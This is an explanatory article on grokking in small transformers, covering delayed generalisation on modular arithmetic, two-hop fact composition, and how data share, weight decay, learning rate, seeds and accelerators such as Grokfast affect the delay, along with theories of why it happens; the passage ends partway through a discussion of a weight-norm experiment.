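# Grokking in transformers: delayed generalisation, multi-hop composition and when to stop training

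## Overfitting, delayed generalisation and the first grokking experiments

Grokking is a late jump in a neural network's performance on examples outside its training data. The network first fits its training examples almost perfectly while still failing on new ones, and it begins to get the new ones right only after much more training, sometimes a thousand times as much. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the effect in small networks trained at OpenAI on tables of arithmetic. The word comes from the science-fiction author Robert A. Heinlein, who used it to mean an understanding so deep that one merges with the thing understood (*How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Quanta Magazine, 2024).

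The researchers discovered grokking by accident. They wanted to know how many solved sums a network needed to see before it could solve the rest, but their networks kept memorising the sums and failing on new ones. In a 2022 talk reported by Quanta Magazine, Alethea Power said that a colleague then went on vacation and forgot to stop a run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours.

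A network that scores badly on new examples may need more training, or it may never learn the rule however long it trains. These two cases can look the same when someone has to decide whether to continue the run.

### The vocabulary of a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights or parameters. Training changes the weights so that the outputs come closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The loss measures how far off they still are. Where a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the network assigns a probability to each, and the usual loss is cross-entropy. With one right answer per example it comes to

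loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of examples and pᵢ is the probability that the network assigned to the right answer of example i. A right answer at probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one at probability ½ adds 0.69, and one at a millionth adds 13.8. Accuracy is a blunter measure: the share of examples on which the right answer came out as the most probable. The two can part company. If a network stays wrong on the same examples and merely becomes more confident in its wrong answers, its accuracy does not move and its loss gets worse.

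At each training step, an optimiser computes the loss on a batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly in a direction that should lower it. The relevant optimisers here are Adam and its variant AdamW. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. If the batch is as large as the training set, an epoch is one step. Otherwise it takes more than one step, and comparing a figure in epochs with a figure in steps requires knowing the batch size.

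The aim of training is generalisation, meaning right answers on examples that played no part in training. To measure it, practitioners hold some of their data back. The textbook Deep Learning with Python describes the standard division into three sets. The optimiser fits the weights to the training set. The practitioner uses the validation set to make choices about the run, such as the number of layers or when to stop, and keeps the test set for a single check at the end. A separate test set is needed because each choice based on validation scores leaks a little information about the validation data into the model, and after enough tuning the validation score overstates how well the model generalises. Grokking researchers use these names more loosely. Power and colleagues had no third set and called every held-out equation "validation", while many later papers call the same kind of data "test".

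### Why practitioners ordinarily stop

*Overfitting*, a lesson in Google's introductory course, defines overfitting as matching the training set so closely that the model fails on new data. The training and validation losses fall together at first, then the validation loss rises while the training loss keeps falling or stays flat. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, readers should expect this pattern with any model and any dataset.

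The usual response to overfitting is early stopping. Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist at the University of Karlsruhe, describes the basic method in *Early Stopping*. One splits the data two to one into training and validation sets, trains on the first, and checks the error on the second every few epochs. Training stops as soon as that error is higher than at the previous check, and one keeps the weights from the earlier check. Real validation curves are too jagged for this rule. One of Prechelt's had 16 local minima before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400. He therefore compared 14 stopping rules across 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, and found that the slower rules gave about 4% lower test error but took about four times as long. He recommended using a fast rule unless a gain of that size is worth the extra training time.

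Most people now use a patience rule, which ends the run when validation error has not improved by at least some small amount for a set number of epochs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* estimates that this saves days of work and many thousands of dollars for a large model.

The case for early stopping is sound, but it has two limits that bear on grokking. Prechelt capped his runs at 3,000 epochs, so his study could not have detected a later recovery. Dive into Deep Learning itself notes that early stopping helps generalisation mainly when the labels are noisy, and tends to add little when they are clean and the classes are truly separable. A table of correct sums has no noise, so the statistical argument for stopping is at its weakest there, although stopping early still saves money.

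The other common guard against overfitting is weight decay, a pull on all weights towards zero at every training step. In the textbook form one adds a penalty to the loss, λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the pull. A weight then stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up. (AdamW shrinks the weights directly instead of going through the loss, so for that optimiser the textbook formula is only an approximation.)

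### A million steps of division

The networks in these experiments are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward block. Attention lets the vector at one position draw information from other positions, and several "heads" do this in parallel. All the experiments here use decoder-only transformers, in which a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One trip from input to output is called a forward pass. In a standard transformer, each layer has its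 own weights, and information moves through the layers in one direction only.

Power and colleagues trained a small transformer of this kind on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation, and computed the loss only on the answer c. In their most dramatic run, the operation was division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round to 0 after 96, as a clock wraps round after 12. The quotient a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For example, 3/2 is 50, because 2 × 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97.

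Each number was a single abstract symbol. The network had no digits and no sign that 50 comes after 49, so it could learn about the numbers only from how they appeared together in equations. Power and colleagues compare the task to solving a sudoku, because the network is given part of a table and has to fill in the blanks.

The whole table has only 9,312 equations, with 97 choices for a and 96 for b, which cannot be zero. Training used a random half of them, 4,656. The transformer had 2 layers, 4 attention heads, vectors of 128 numbers and about 400,000 parameters outside its token embeddings (the vectors it stores for the symbols). That is roughly 86 parameters per training equation, ample room to memorise them all. Power and colleagues report a batch size of 512 for most of their experiments. If this run used it too, an epoch took about 9 steps, and the run's million steps made roughly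 110,000 passes over the training set.

The stages below come from curves on a logarithmic scale, so they are good to the order of magnitude and no better.

| Training step | Passes over the training data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| about 100 | about 11 | Validation loss began to rise |
| under 1,000 | under 110 | Training accuracy came close to 100% |
| about 100,000 | about 11,000 | Validation loss began to fall again; first clear signs of generalisation |
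| close to 1,000,000 | close to 110,000 | Validation accuracy came close to 100% |

A simple early-stopping rule would have ended this run at around step 100. Prechelt's outer limit of 3,000 epochs would have ended it near step 27,000, when the network was still little better than guessing among 97 symbols. Every signal used in the standard advice favoured stopping throughout that period. Validation loss was rising while validation accuracy stayed near 1%, as happens when a network assigns increasing probability to wrong answers.

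Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, divide such a run into a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase. Saturation is the point where training accuracy reaches its ceiling, 99% or more, and the delay is the number of steps between saturation and high accuracy on held-out examples. In this run the delay was most of a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead defines the delay as the time to fit the test data divided by the time to fit the training data, which would be about a thousand for this run.

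A network can fit half the table and fail on the other half because two different mechanisms produce the same training score. A lookup table stores each of the 4,656 training answers separately and is useless on the remaining 4,656, while the rule is a single operation that covers the whole table. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that training accuracy cannot tell them apart. Held-out accuracy distinguishes them unusually well here because the table is finite and one can check every held-out entry. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) gives this advantage as a reason for working with modular arithmetic. The lack of a third data set matters little here, because tuning on validation scores can inflate a result somewhat but does not raise accuracy from 1% to nearly 100%.

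Grokking is reproducible. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), for example, reproduced it on addition modulo 97, again with half the table in training. But Power and colleagues chose the conditions that produced the thousandfold delay. They said they wanted to show how late generalisation can begin, so they switched off weight decay and raised the limit from their usual 100,000 steps to a million. Most of their other runs used weight decay, which was among the most effective aids to generalisation in their comparisons. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a more typical delay on multiplication modulo 113, with strong weight decay and 30% of the table in training. That network had memorised its examples by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, about 20 to 30 times as long. The task, network and data share all differ from the 2022 run, so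 the shorter delay can't be attributed to weight decay alone.

Training for longer does not always lead to generalisation. On one of the operations that Power and colleagues tried, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training equations but never generalised within the step limit, even with 95% of the table in training. It might have generalised in a longer run, but the experiment did not test this.

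### From a filled-in table to chained facts

Modular arithmetic is a narrow test bed. Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that it is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the tasks that networks now perform. People want language models to combine facts they have learned separately. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether grokking can produce this ability.

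Their example uses two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Each is an atomic fact, a single stored link. The two links can be written as (Barack, wife, Michelle) and (Michelle, born in, 1964). Someone who knows both can complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in …" without having seen it before. The completed sentence is an inferred fact, and chaining the two links to reach it is two-hop composition. Michelle is the bridge entity because she ends the first hop and begins the second.

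A model can do this by writing out the intermediate steps, which are called a chain of thought. Once it has written that Barack's wife is Michelle, her name is part of its input, and only one lookup remains. In implicit reasoning, the model writes no intermediate steps and has to reach 1964 in one forward pass, using only what its weights store. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) defines implicit reasoning as deriving new information from stored parameters without external tools. Within that single pass, the network has to identify Michelle in its middle layers, early enough for the remaining layers to look up her year of birth.

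Success on the division table is little evidence that a transformer can use one stored fact to find another. A network that has learned division can discard its stored answers, but no rule gives Michelle's year of birth, so the model must store it and retrieve it through another stored fact. Division can also be done in two steps, by inverting b and then multiplying by a, but the training data contain only finished quotients, so the network never has to learn inverses separately and use them later.

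The table also cannot test the harder case for composition, in which a model has learned a fact singly but never used it in a chain. With half of the table in training, each number appears as the dividend in about 48 training equations and as the divisor in about 48 more. A held-out equation is therefore a new pairing of two symbols that the model has already seen in the operation dozens of times. Omitting a number from every training equation would not create the harder case, because the model would have no way to learn what that symbol stood for.

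Wang and colleagues tested both cases on an invented set of entities and relations. The transformer learned to combine two facts if each had appeared in other chains during training, though it did so late, as in the division run. It still failed to combine them after 2 million steps if each fact had appeared only on its own.

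## Choosing the data, regularisation and optimiser

Too little data or weight decay can keep held-out accuracy near chance throughout a long run, so a failure like that of Wang and colleagues' transformer is evidence about the network only if the settings were suitable for generalisation. Most of the evidence on settings comes from arithmetic tables, where runs take so little compute that researchers can repeat them many times.

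### How much data to train on

The delay is very sensitive to the share of the table used for training. Power and colleagues measured this on S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The product of two rearrangements is the result of doing one after the other, and the order matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the opposite order gives CABDE. They represented each rearrangement as one abstract symbol. The full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 equations, one for each ordered pair.

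When training used about 25 to 30% of this table, removing one percentage point (144 equations) raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%. These increases compound, so removing five points would multiply the time by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. A network that needed 50,000 steps at 30% would need roughly 270,000 to 380,000 at 25%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the data shrank, so nearly all the extra time came after the network had fit the training set. Long delays were typical close to the smallest training set that worked within the step limit. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time.

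Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, offer a reason why there should be a smallest workable training set. Their toy network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a "decoder", their term for all the layers after the embeddings. Suppose the network has learned in training that 6 + 8 = 14. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and has to answer 14, even though that sum was not in the training data.

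Each pair of training sums with the same answer pushes four embeddings towards this condition. With enough pairs, the only arrangement that satisfies them all is a row of evenly spaced points, and every held-out sum then comes out right. With too few, other arrangements fit the training data equally well. Liu and colleagues model the embeddings as if they were minimising

ℓ = (1/Z) · average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|²

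where the average runs over pairs of training sums with i + j = m + n, and Z is the total squared length of the embeddings. The number of steps to reach the evenly spaced row is then about 1/(rη). Here η is the learning rate of the embeddings, and r is the rate at which the slowest remaining error dies away, which depends only on which sums are in the training set. For addition of the numbers 0 to 9, r is almost always zero if training uses less than about 40% of the sums, so no amount of training would help. Above that share, r grows with the data and the time falls.

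Trained networks showed a threshold at about the same place. The predicted times matched the observed ones only in their general trend, which is unsurprising because the theory leaves out the decoder's own learning. The 40% figure is specific to this ten-number table and can't be assumed for other tasks, as the S5 results at 25% show.

### Which rules a network can learn

More data does not always lead to generalisation. In the 2022 experiments, it did not help with x³ + xy² + y. Power and colleagues' networks did generalise on an awkward-looking operation that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. Operations that give the same answer in either order, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar operations where order matters, such as x − y. Power and colleagues suggest that a transformer can learn the former easily by ignoring the positions of its inputs.

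*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) explains why a network with two fully connected layers can solve one large family of operations, and gives explicit weights for addition modulo p. Each hidden unit has a frequency k. It adds a wave for the first number n, cos(2πkn/p + a), to a wave for the second number m, cos(2πkm/p + b), and squares the total. Squaring produces several terms, one of which, cos(2πk(n + m)/p + a + b), depends on the two numbers only through their sum. The output layer compares this term with a matching wave for each candidate answer q. When q is the right answer, the contributions from all the hidden units line up and add. For every other q they cancel, as do the leftover terms from the squaring, if the network has enough units with random a and b.

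Ordinary training produced nearly the same weights. The construction also works for any operation of the form f(n) + g(m), because f(n) and g(m) can replace n and m. Gromov's network also learned multiplication, though he had no such formula for it. Operations that mix sums and products were much harder to learn. Learning x² + xy + y² required more than 95% of the table, and held-out accuracy on x³ + xy² + y never rose above 1%.

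Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, found a similar divide in a two-layer transformer trained on half of each table. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and x² + y² all generalised, but held-out accuracy never exceeded 78% on x² + xy + y² or x³ + xy. Gromov's result suggests that more data might have made x² + xy + y² generalise.

According to Gromov, nobody can yet predict which operations a given network will learn. So if a network fails to learn one, it is worth training the same network on an operation known to be learnable, such as addition, before attributing the failure to the settings. For chained facts, the natural measure of the data is the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, rather than the share of a table used for training.

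### Weight decay and learning rate

Power and colleagues compared ways of helping their network generalise on S5 within 100,000 steps. They tried smaller batches, noise added to the weights or to their updates, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less.

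In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, using the AdamW optimiser and three runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
| 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
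| 5.0 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

They name 5.0 as the best value, but the evidence is weak. When they repeated that setting with five runs, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as for five runs at 1.0. It is safer to conclude that values from 0.5 to 5 worked about equally well and that 0.1 was several times slower. None of the values tested was too strong for the transformer.

It did find one for a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers without attention. With plain gradient descent plus momentum (which carries part of each update into the next), the perceptron's mean delay was shortest, about 25,000 steps, at a weight decay of 0.001. At 0.002 the network could not fit its training data. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) also reports that stronger weight decay shortened the delay up to a point and then prevented full generalisation.

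The learning rate sets the size of each update. Power and colleagues found that it had to lie within about one order of magnitude for the model to generalise on S5. Xu found no such narrow window. At all six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01, the same four operations generalised and the same two failed. Generalisation took about 136,000 steps at the lowest rate and about 200 at the highest. The two results are compatible because Power and colleagues varied the learning rate without weight decay, on a different table and with a limit of 100,000 steps. Xu's slowest runs would not have generalised within that limit.

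In the usual implementation of AdamW, lowering the learning rate also weakens weight decay, because each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, that is 0.1% per step, enough to halve a weight in about 700 steps if the gradients from the training examples do not counteract it. Xu also tried a learning rate of 0.00005 with a weight decay of 0.1, which makes the shrinkage per step 200 times smaller. Addition then took about 570,000 steps instead of 2,900, or roughly 200 times as long. The close match may be partly coincidence, since that network also had a third layer and a different Adam setting.

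### Tuning the delay away

Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay together and sorted the runs into four outcomes. In comprehension, training and validation accuracy both pass 90% within 100,000 steps, less than 1,000 steps apart. In grokking, both pass 90% within that limit, but validation accuracy does so at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy. In memorisation only training accuracy passes 90% in that time, and in confusion neither does.

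These labels depend on the step limit. The million-step division run from 2022 would count as memorisation here, because its validation accuracy had barely begun to rise at step 100,000.

On the resulting maps, a fast-learning decoder memorised when weight decay was low and ended in the confusion phase when it was very strong. Grokking occurred in a band between memorisation and comprehension, so Liu and colleagues suggested that it is a symptom of badly tuned settings. In their account, a powerful decoder can fit the training answers from embeddings in any arrangement, so it fits them before the embeddings become organised.

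Their remedy is to regularise the decoder. On addition modulo 53, a transformer grokked when they used the same optimiser settings for the embeddings and decoder. It generalised much earlier when they applied weight decay only to the decoder. With heavy dropout in the decoder, it generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. This is better than waiting if the goal is a working model, but a researcher studying grokking has to avoid settings that remove the delay.

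### Attention and depth

Grokking does not depend on attention. Gromov's two-layer network had none, and it grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay or other regularisation. Adding momentum reduced the training time and the amount of data the network needed.

Manir and Rupa compared a transformer with a four-layer perceptron. Over five runs each, the mean delay was 45,600 steps for the perceptron and 50,800 for the transformer, a ratio of 1.11. The transformer's delays varied much more, with a standard deviation of 22,565 steps against 5,550. The paper's abstract still gives the 1.11 ratio, but a later experiment in the paper replaces it with 1.90. That experiment used each network's best weight decay from the sweeps, and the mean delays were 26,800 steps for the perceptron and 50,800 for the transformer. Manir and Rupa attribute the change to the transformer's weight decay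 having been wrong in the first comparison. This explanation does not fit their results, because the transformer's mean was the same in both comparisons and only the perceptron's changed.

Even the second comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. The transformer used AdamW, while the perceptron used gradient descent with momentum. The perceptron also added the two number embeddings together, so it treated a + b and b + a as the same input from the first step, which the transformer had to learn to do. A gap of less than twofold under those conditions is small compared with the five- to eightfold effect of removing five percentage points of the data from S5.

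In Manir and Rupa's depth experiments, a four-layer perceptron failed to grok in all five runs, while two-layer and eight-layer networks mostly succeeded. The four-layer network probably failed because of excessive weight decay, rather than because it was stuck in a memorised solution, as Manir and Rupa suggest. It never reached 99% training accuracy, so it had not memorised the data. A wider four-layer network with a quarter of the weight decay and a higher learning rate grokked in all five runs.

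### Why one run is not enough

A seed is the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. It can greatly affect how long generalisation is delayed. When Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer perceptron under identical settings, four seeds gave delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and a fifth did not generalise within 400,000 steps.

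Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied this with a transformer of only 11,856 parameters, small enough to train hundreds of times. The tasks were arithmetic modulo 10 or less, and a run counted as a success if held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. Early results had suggested three striking findings, and Ootani's own further experiments overturned all of them:

- Changing the number of processor threads seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%. Across 300 seeds, the network succeeded 74 times with one thread and 81 times with four.
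- Training on a graphics processor seemed to suppress generalisation, with 45% success against 95% on an ordinary processor. Across 100 seeds, the counts were 85 and 86.
- The network seemed unable to learn ab + cd modulo 10. It learned the task almost perfectly once training covered 40% of the table instead of about 8%.

Ootani blames the choice of seed for all three. That fits the first two, but the third was already based on ten seeds, all of which failed. Running more seeds would only have confirmed the failure, whereas adding more data changed the outcome.

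Individual runs were still sensitive to rounding error. Changing the number of threads, which affects only the order in which the processor adds numbers, reversed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. These reversals went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the success rate barely changed. Weight decay had a much larger effect on the success rate, which was 20% with no weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. A value that suits a larger transformer can therefore stop a tiny one from learning.

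Held-out accuracy followed closely behind training accuracy in these runs, so they are better evidence about whether a network generalises than about how long it takes. Ootani's statistical advice applies more widely: a success rate from ten seeds is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way, so differences of less than 30 points may be noise.

### Grokfast and other accelerators

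A gradient is the list of adjustments that would lower the loss fastest at a given step. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, start from the idea that quick fluctuations in the gradient drive memorisation, while its slow drift drives generalisation. Their method amplifies the drift. At each step it updates a running average of past gradients and adds a multiple of that average to the current one:

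μ ← αμ + (1 − α)g, then g′ = g + λμ

Here g is the current gradient, α sets how far back the average μ reaches, and λ sets the strength of the boost. The optimiser receives g′ instead of g. Lee and colleagues recommend α between 0.8 and 0.99 and λ between 0.1 and 5.

Grokfast's headline speed-up of about 50 times, on multiplication modulo 97, came from an earlier version of the method that averages the last 100 gradients. The baseline needed 39,890 steps to reach 95% validation accuracy. The method alone cut this to 2,940 steps, a speed-up of about 13.6 times, and adding a weight decay of 0.01 brought the total to about 50 times. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so training was about 20 times faster in clock time. The running average shown above needs far less memory than this earlier version.

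That baseline was slow. Xu's transformer reached 90% on the same operation in about 2,600 steps using only AdamW with a weight decay of 1, though the networks and thresholds differ. Beating the baseline therefore doesn't show that Grokfast beats well-tuned weight decay, and the only direct comparison among later papers doesn't settle the question. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports a mean of 27,200 steps for tuned weight decay and 372,100 for Grokfast. However, it ran Grokfast with α = 0.999, outside the recommended range, and with a weight decay of 0.1, while the competing runs used 1.0. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), which treats Grokfast as the standard accelerator, sets α to 0.98.

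No single combination of settings suits every task. In *NeuralGrok* (2025), raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 made Grokfast quicker on a + b modulo 97 but stopped the network from learning ac + bd − e modulo 7 in the same number of steps.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* proposes a different way to speed up grokking, ⊥Grad, which removes the part of the gradient that only scales the existing weights up or down. In the paper's comparison, ⊥Grad generalised sooner than the best weight decay setting, and training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time. Because this result comes from the paper that introduced the method, an independent test against tuned weight decay would be stronger evidence.

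### A starting configuration

For a small transformer on a table of roughly 10,000 equations, Power and colleagues' default settings are a sensible place to begin:

- **Network:** 2 layers, 4 attention heads and vectors of 128 numbers, with ordinary starting weights. (Large ones are among the causes of grokking that *Position* (2025) lists.)
- **Data:** half of the table, or less if the aim is to study the delay.
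- **Optimiser:** AdamW with learning rate 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.98 (the settings for Adam's own running averages), and a linear warm-up over the first 10 steps.
- **Weight decay:** 1, with 0.1 as the first alternative for a very small network.
- **Batch size:** 512 examples or half the training set, whichever is smaller.
- **Length:** 100,000 steps, or 500,000 if the training set is close to the smallest that works.
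- **Seeds:** at least five, and ten or more to compare two settings.

Xu's similar configuration learned addition, subtraction and multiplication in about 2,600 to 3,400 steps. If addition is still at chance after 20,000 steps with these settings, a bug is more likely than a long delay.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy never reaches 99% | Weight decay too strong for the network | Halve it, then cut it tenfold |
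| Training accuracy is at its ceiling, but held-out accuracy stays at chance | Too little data, weak weight decay, a low learning rate, or an operation the network cannot learn | Train on addition as a check; then add data, weight decay and steps, in that order |
| Held-out accuracy rises but stalls well short of 100% | Too little data for this operation, or slightly too much weight decay | Add data; then lower weight decay |
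| Some seeds generalise and others do not | Settings close to a threshold | Add data, and report the success rate |
| Training and held-out accuracy rise together | Ample data or good tuning | Nothing, unless the delay is the object of study; then use less data |

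## Explanations of the delay and how to test them

Once a network gets every training example right, the training loss is close to zero and its gradient is small. An explanation of grokking has to identify what keeps changing the network after that, and why the change leads towards the rule. More data, stronger weight decay and smaller starting weights all tend to shorten the delay, but several mechanisms would produce that pattern, so telling them apart requires experiments in which they would produce different results. Grokking without weight decay, as in the million-step division run, is the hardest case to explain with most of these mechanisms.

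### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that two circuits compete inside the network, one that recalls memorised answers and one that applies the general rule. The circuits need weights of different sizes to fit the same training examples, and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights.

The circuits compete through the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities for the candidate answers. When every training answer is already right, scaling up all the logits still lowers the cross-entropy loss, because the right answers become more probable. But larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Training settles where these two effects balance. At that balance, a circuit that produces large logits from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficient, ends up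 stronger.

A toy cost model shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose that storing one training example costs c in squared weights, so that memorising D examples costs cD. The rule costs a fixed amount G, however many examples there are. The rule is cheaper when

cD > G, that is, when D > D_crit = G/c

If the rule cost as much as 1,400 stored equations, a network trained on 1,000 equations would go on memorising. With 4,000 equations, memorising would cost almost three times as much as the rule. Weight decay of strength λ turns the two costs into penalties of λcD and λG, and λ cancels from the comparison. Stronger weight decay should therefore speed up the switch without moving the threshold. (Real costs need not rise in a straight line, and in two-hop tasks they depend on how many facts each circuit has to store.)

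The threshold produces a delay only if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues assume this difference in speed and do not explain it. They checked the logic in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training data. The simulation grokked when the rule needed a smaller weight norm than memorisation and was slower to learn. When the rule needed a larger norm, the test loss never fell, and when both were equally fast to learn, the delay disappeared.

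They then measured how large the weights had to be to produce logits of a given size in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorising, they trained on random labels, which no rule fits. To isolate the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logits' size came from wave-like terms similar to those in Gromov's construction. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the rule-based networks did not. The weight size needed varied considerably between seeds, so the threshold must differ somewhat from run to run.

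The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalised will lose the rule if it continues training on fewer than D_crit examples, because memorising them is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They tested it by training networks on the whole table and then continuing on subsets of different sizes. Below a certain size, accuracy on the removed equations fell from high to near zero, even though the networks had seen no new or conflicting examples. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as expected given that λ cancels.

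A lack of information in the training set does not explain this result well. In the theory of Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, a small training set is not enough to determine the evenly spaced embeddings. But a network that already has those embeddings fits any subset perfectly, and nothing in the theory implies that it would move away from them.

Near the threshold, the network could end up with one circuit or a mixture, depending on how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights. If output is proportional to the weights, the penalty on a circuit's weights rises with the square of its contribution, and the mixture with the smallest total penalty gives the rule a share of cD/(cD + G). That share is half at the threshold and three quarters at three times the threshold. If output grows faster than the square of the weights, one circuit alone always has a smaller penalty than any mixture.

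Varma and colleagues looked for mixtures, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs, each trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 equations. At least 6 runs ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in the one they show. Many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked runs would have done the same with more training. The experiment therefore shows that long plateaus at partial accuracy occur, but is weaker evidence that a mixture can be the final state.

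### The size of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. They fixed the norm at a series of values, minimised the training loss at each one, and recorded the resulting training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high at very small norms and near zero at larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at a norm w_c. Above w_c, a network can fit its training data and still fail on new examples.

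A network that starts with a large norm w₀ quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and weight decay then shrinks the weights slowly. If λ is the fraction by which they shrink at each step, and the training gradients are negligible, the norm after t steps is about w₀e^(−λt). It reaches w_c at

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/λ

Halving λ doubles the delay, while doubling the starting norm adds only 0.69/λ steps. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found that the time a one-layer transformer took to generalise on addition modulo 113 was inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. In Manir and Rupa's transformer, however, the delay was about the same at weight decays from 0.5 to 5.

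Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this idea to produce grokking outside arithmetic. They trained a network on 1,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, with enlarged starting weights, and test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. A recurrent network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the training set within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000. For a network trained on 200 molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size, the error in predicting a chemical property dropped sharply at around step 10,000. The review and molecule networks did not grok with ordinary starting weights.

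These results show that oversized weights can cause a delay, but the training sets also had to be small. With large samples of reviews or molecules, the training and test losses had similar shapes, with no gap between them that would allow grokking.

Arithmetic networks grok even with ordinary starting weights, which the account must also explain. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark propose that the suitable weight norm depends on how well the network represents its inputs. For addition modulo p, the later layers must sort on the order of p² cases if the embeddings are random, but only about p if they are well organised. A norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for organised ones. In the reverse experiment, they held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout training, and the delay almost vanished.

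Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out a gap in this explanation. In many simple networks, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies every output by c^L, where L is typically the number of layers. This changes the weight norm but not which answer scores highest. Such networks can therefore give the same answers at any norm, so the norm cannot by itself decide whether they generalise and must act through the course of training.

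### Holding the norm fixed

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a June 2026 preprint by Truong, Doan and colleagues, tests this with an intervention. The main experiments used a two-layer perceptron on addition modulo 59. In ordinary training, the network generalised when its weight norm had fallen to about 55. This value looks like a threshold because it varied by only 1 to 2% as the share of the table used for training rose from 30% to 65%.

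Truong and colleagues then took networks that had memorised their examples and rescaled all the weights after every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at grokking. If the usual value were a true threshold, networks held above it would never generalise. They did generalise, but later:

| Norm held at (ρ) | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
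| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The times fit an exponential law, T ∝ e^(kρ), with k close to 7.5. Raising the held norm by 10% of its usual value therefore roughly doubles the time. The same exponent fitted four table sizes, from modulo 41 to modulo 71. In a finer sweep, the law held up to about ρ = 1.25, but at 1.30 the network generalised in about 70% of the predicted time.

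None of the runs at 1.30 had generalised by step 20,000. An earlier version of the experiment stopped there, and Truong and colleagues had concluded from it that a high norm prevents grokking.

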